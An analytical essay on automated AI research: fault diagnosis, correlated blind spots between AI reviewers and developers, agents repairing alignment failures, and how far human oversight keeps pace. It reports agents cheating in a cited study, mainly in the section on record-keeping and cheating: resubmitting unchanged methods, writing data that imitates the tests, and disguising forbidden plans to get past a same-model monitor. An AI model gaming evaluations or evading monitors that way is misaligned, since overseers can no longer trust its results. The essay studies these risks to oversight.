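After most past substitutions, engineers could put the old component back and see whether a failure went away, but automated researchers might change the data filter, the architecture and the training algorithm in the same week. The closest precedent is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which combined several changes. Restoring the old model therefore didn't reveal which change had made the new one flatter users.

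Complete records would make this much easier. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, one after another, and one of them introduces a fault. Engineers rebuild the version that existed after 500 changes and test it. If it has the fault, the faulty change is among the first 500, and otherwise it is among the last 500. Each further test halves the remaining changes in the same way, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each test needs a 30-minute training run, the search takes five hours, but with three-week runs it takes 30 weeks. The method also assumes that a single test reliably shows whether the fault is present, which is unlikely for a rare failure.

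People also used to design the pipeline around a learned component, including the experiments that tested it. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at Google DeepMind now control part of its computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. The company keeps the agents' reasoning visible to people and hasn't said how much of the budget they control. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

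The most important difference may be in diagnosis. An AI reviewer may well share an AI developer's blind spots, especially if both run on the same model, whereas a heatmap doesn't share the horse classifier's. Suppose the developer overlooks 100 faults. A reviewer that misses 10% of all faults would leave 10 of these if its mistakes were independent of the developer's, but might leave 60 if the two tended to make the same mistakes.

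Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could defeat automated alignment research even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks, which have no clear-cut test of success.
2. People find many of these tasks hard to supervise.
3. Systematic errors can therefore get past both people and agents, and developers become confident that a system is safe when it isn't.

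They contrast this with a research programme that simply finds no solution, where the developers would at least know that they had failed.

However, agents can do things that earlier learned components couldn't, such as write readable code, record their reasons for each change and run more tests than people have time for. Google DeepMind valued AlphaEvolve's code for being readable, although Herrmann and Pallez found that even a very short program from such a search can be hard to understand. Agents can also help with diagnosis, as Ekka did with silent bugs, but Ekka needed a second program that ran the model correctly. If AI has designed everything, developers may have no trusted program to use for that comparison.

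### Agents that repair known alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents under conditions that gave them many of these advantages. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to repair small open models that showed ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had found, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate evaluator.

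The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares. For two tests, this is the square root of the product of the two shares. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3, so an agent gains little by improving on one test and neglecting another.

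For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The team also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours per idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

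In another test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it assembled about 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The scores cover only these ten failures, but the result suggests that a weaker model can help fix alignment failures in a stronger successor.

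The experiment also shows what good record-keeping by agents might look like. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper on the method, the reasons for it and the data. The system then froze the paper so the agent couldn't revise it after seeing the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. Another rejected the method if the code differed from the paper or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. When Li and Talwalkar checked papers on architecture search, they found that human researchers had often done worse.

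But the agents produced 1,601 of these papers. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take 534 hours, or about 13 working weeks. The methods became more complicated as each run progressed. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage, the more complicated ones had little or no advantage. Some of the added complexity may therefore have made the methods harder to read without making them better.

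Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Other agents wrote training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The team didn't report any methods that came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because the 39 attempts are only those the monitoring caught. The monitor that approved the code ran on the same model as the agents, and the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

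The experiment automated fixing failures much more than anticipating or diagnosing them. People had already discovered the ten failures and built tests for them, and agents were scored on improving the test results, whether or not they understood why a model misbehaved. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. They suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations of AI to predict those of the next, but they haven't tried it.

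They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each experiment on such failures would take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

### What the labs have measured

It is unclear how much of their own work the labs have automated. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. It also found that AI was taking over some parts of the work but people were still involved.

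A month later, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Under that definition, the two statements are compatible, since AI could help with many steps while the slowest ones still limit the overall pace.

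Even when people are still involved, they may not understand a change well enough to predict how it might fail. Someone who asks for a new data filter and glances at the result has directed the work but may not know which documents the filter rejects.

People also have much more code to check. The Decoder reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, all of it reviewed by human developers. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If they spent as many hours on review as before, each line of code would get an eighth of the review time. They could spend more time on review, since they write less code themselves, or leave some of the reviewing to AI.

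Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI's agents were therefore better at watching for problems than at some of the core engineering, so people may hand over part of the diagnosis to AI before they hand over all of the design.

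No lab seems to have published a test of how well its staff understand the research code that AI writes for them. OpenAI does have a stated rule. According to gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026), its co-founder Greg Brockman wanted a human to be accountable for every piece of merged code, and wanted people to understand the code they submit. But the data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) cover lines of code changed, experiments run, how researchers spend their time and what they think about using AI, rather than how well they understand the code.

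Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Engineers could plant similar faults in AI-written and human-written training code, then time how long other engineers take to find them. Naveed and colleagues recommend this kind of fault injection for testing monitoring systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of metrics, including some for whether oversight keeps pace with automated research. They warn that existing data, mostly benchmarks of what AI can do, may not show whether it does.

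### How much eight precedents can show

The precedents cover only about eight broad kinds of component: image features, feed rankings, search rankings, architectures with their hyperparameters, image augmentation, rewards, data filters and training algorithms. Even if all of them supported the same conclusion, they would be weaker evidence than eight independent cases.

Most of the substitutions relied on neural networks and became practical when computing power got cheaper. A few companies carried out many of them. Google or its subsidiaries worked on YouTube's recommendations, architecture search, AutoAugment, VeLO, Lion and DataRater, so its habits could have shaped several of the results. Some components also build on others. A reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned from filtered data, so a fault in the data filter can cause a fault in the reward.

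A standard formula shows how much such overlap matters when people average the results of n cases:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two results. With eight cases and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent cases is 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it would have to be close to zero for the eight cases to count as eight independent ones.

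We wouldn't learn much about automated diagnosis from more precedents of the same kind either, because people did the diagnosing in almost all of them. Google called its scenarios for automated AI research "abstract, uncertain, and novel" in its safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. In one scenario, AI progresses too fast for the people overseeing it to respond.

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress would speed up or level off as AI did more of the research. Their forecasts rested on different assumptions about how AI research works, so experts on both sides could see the same new data from the labs and keep their views.
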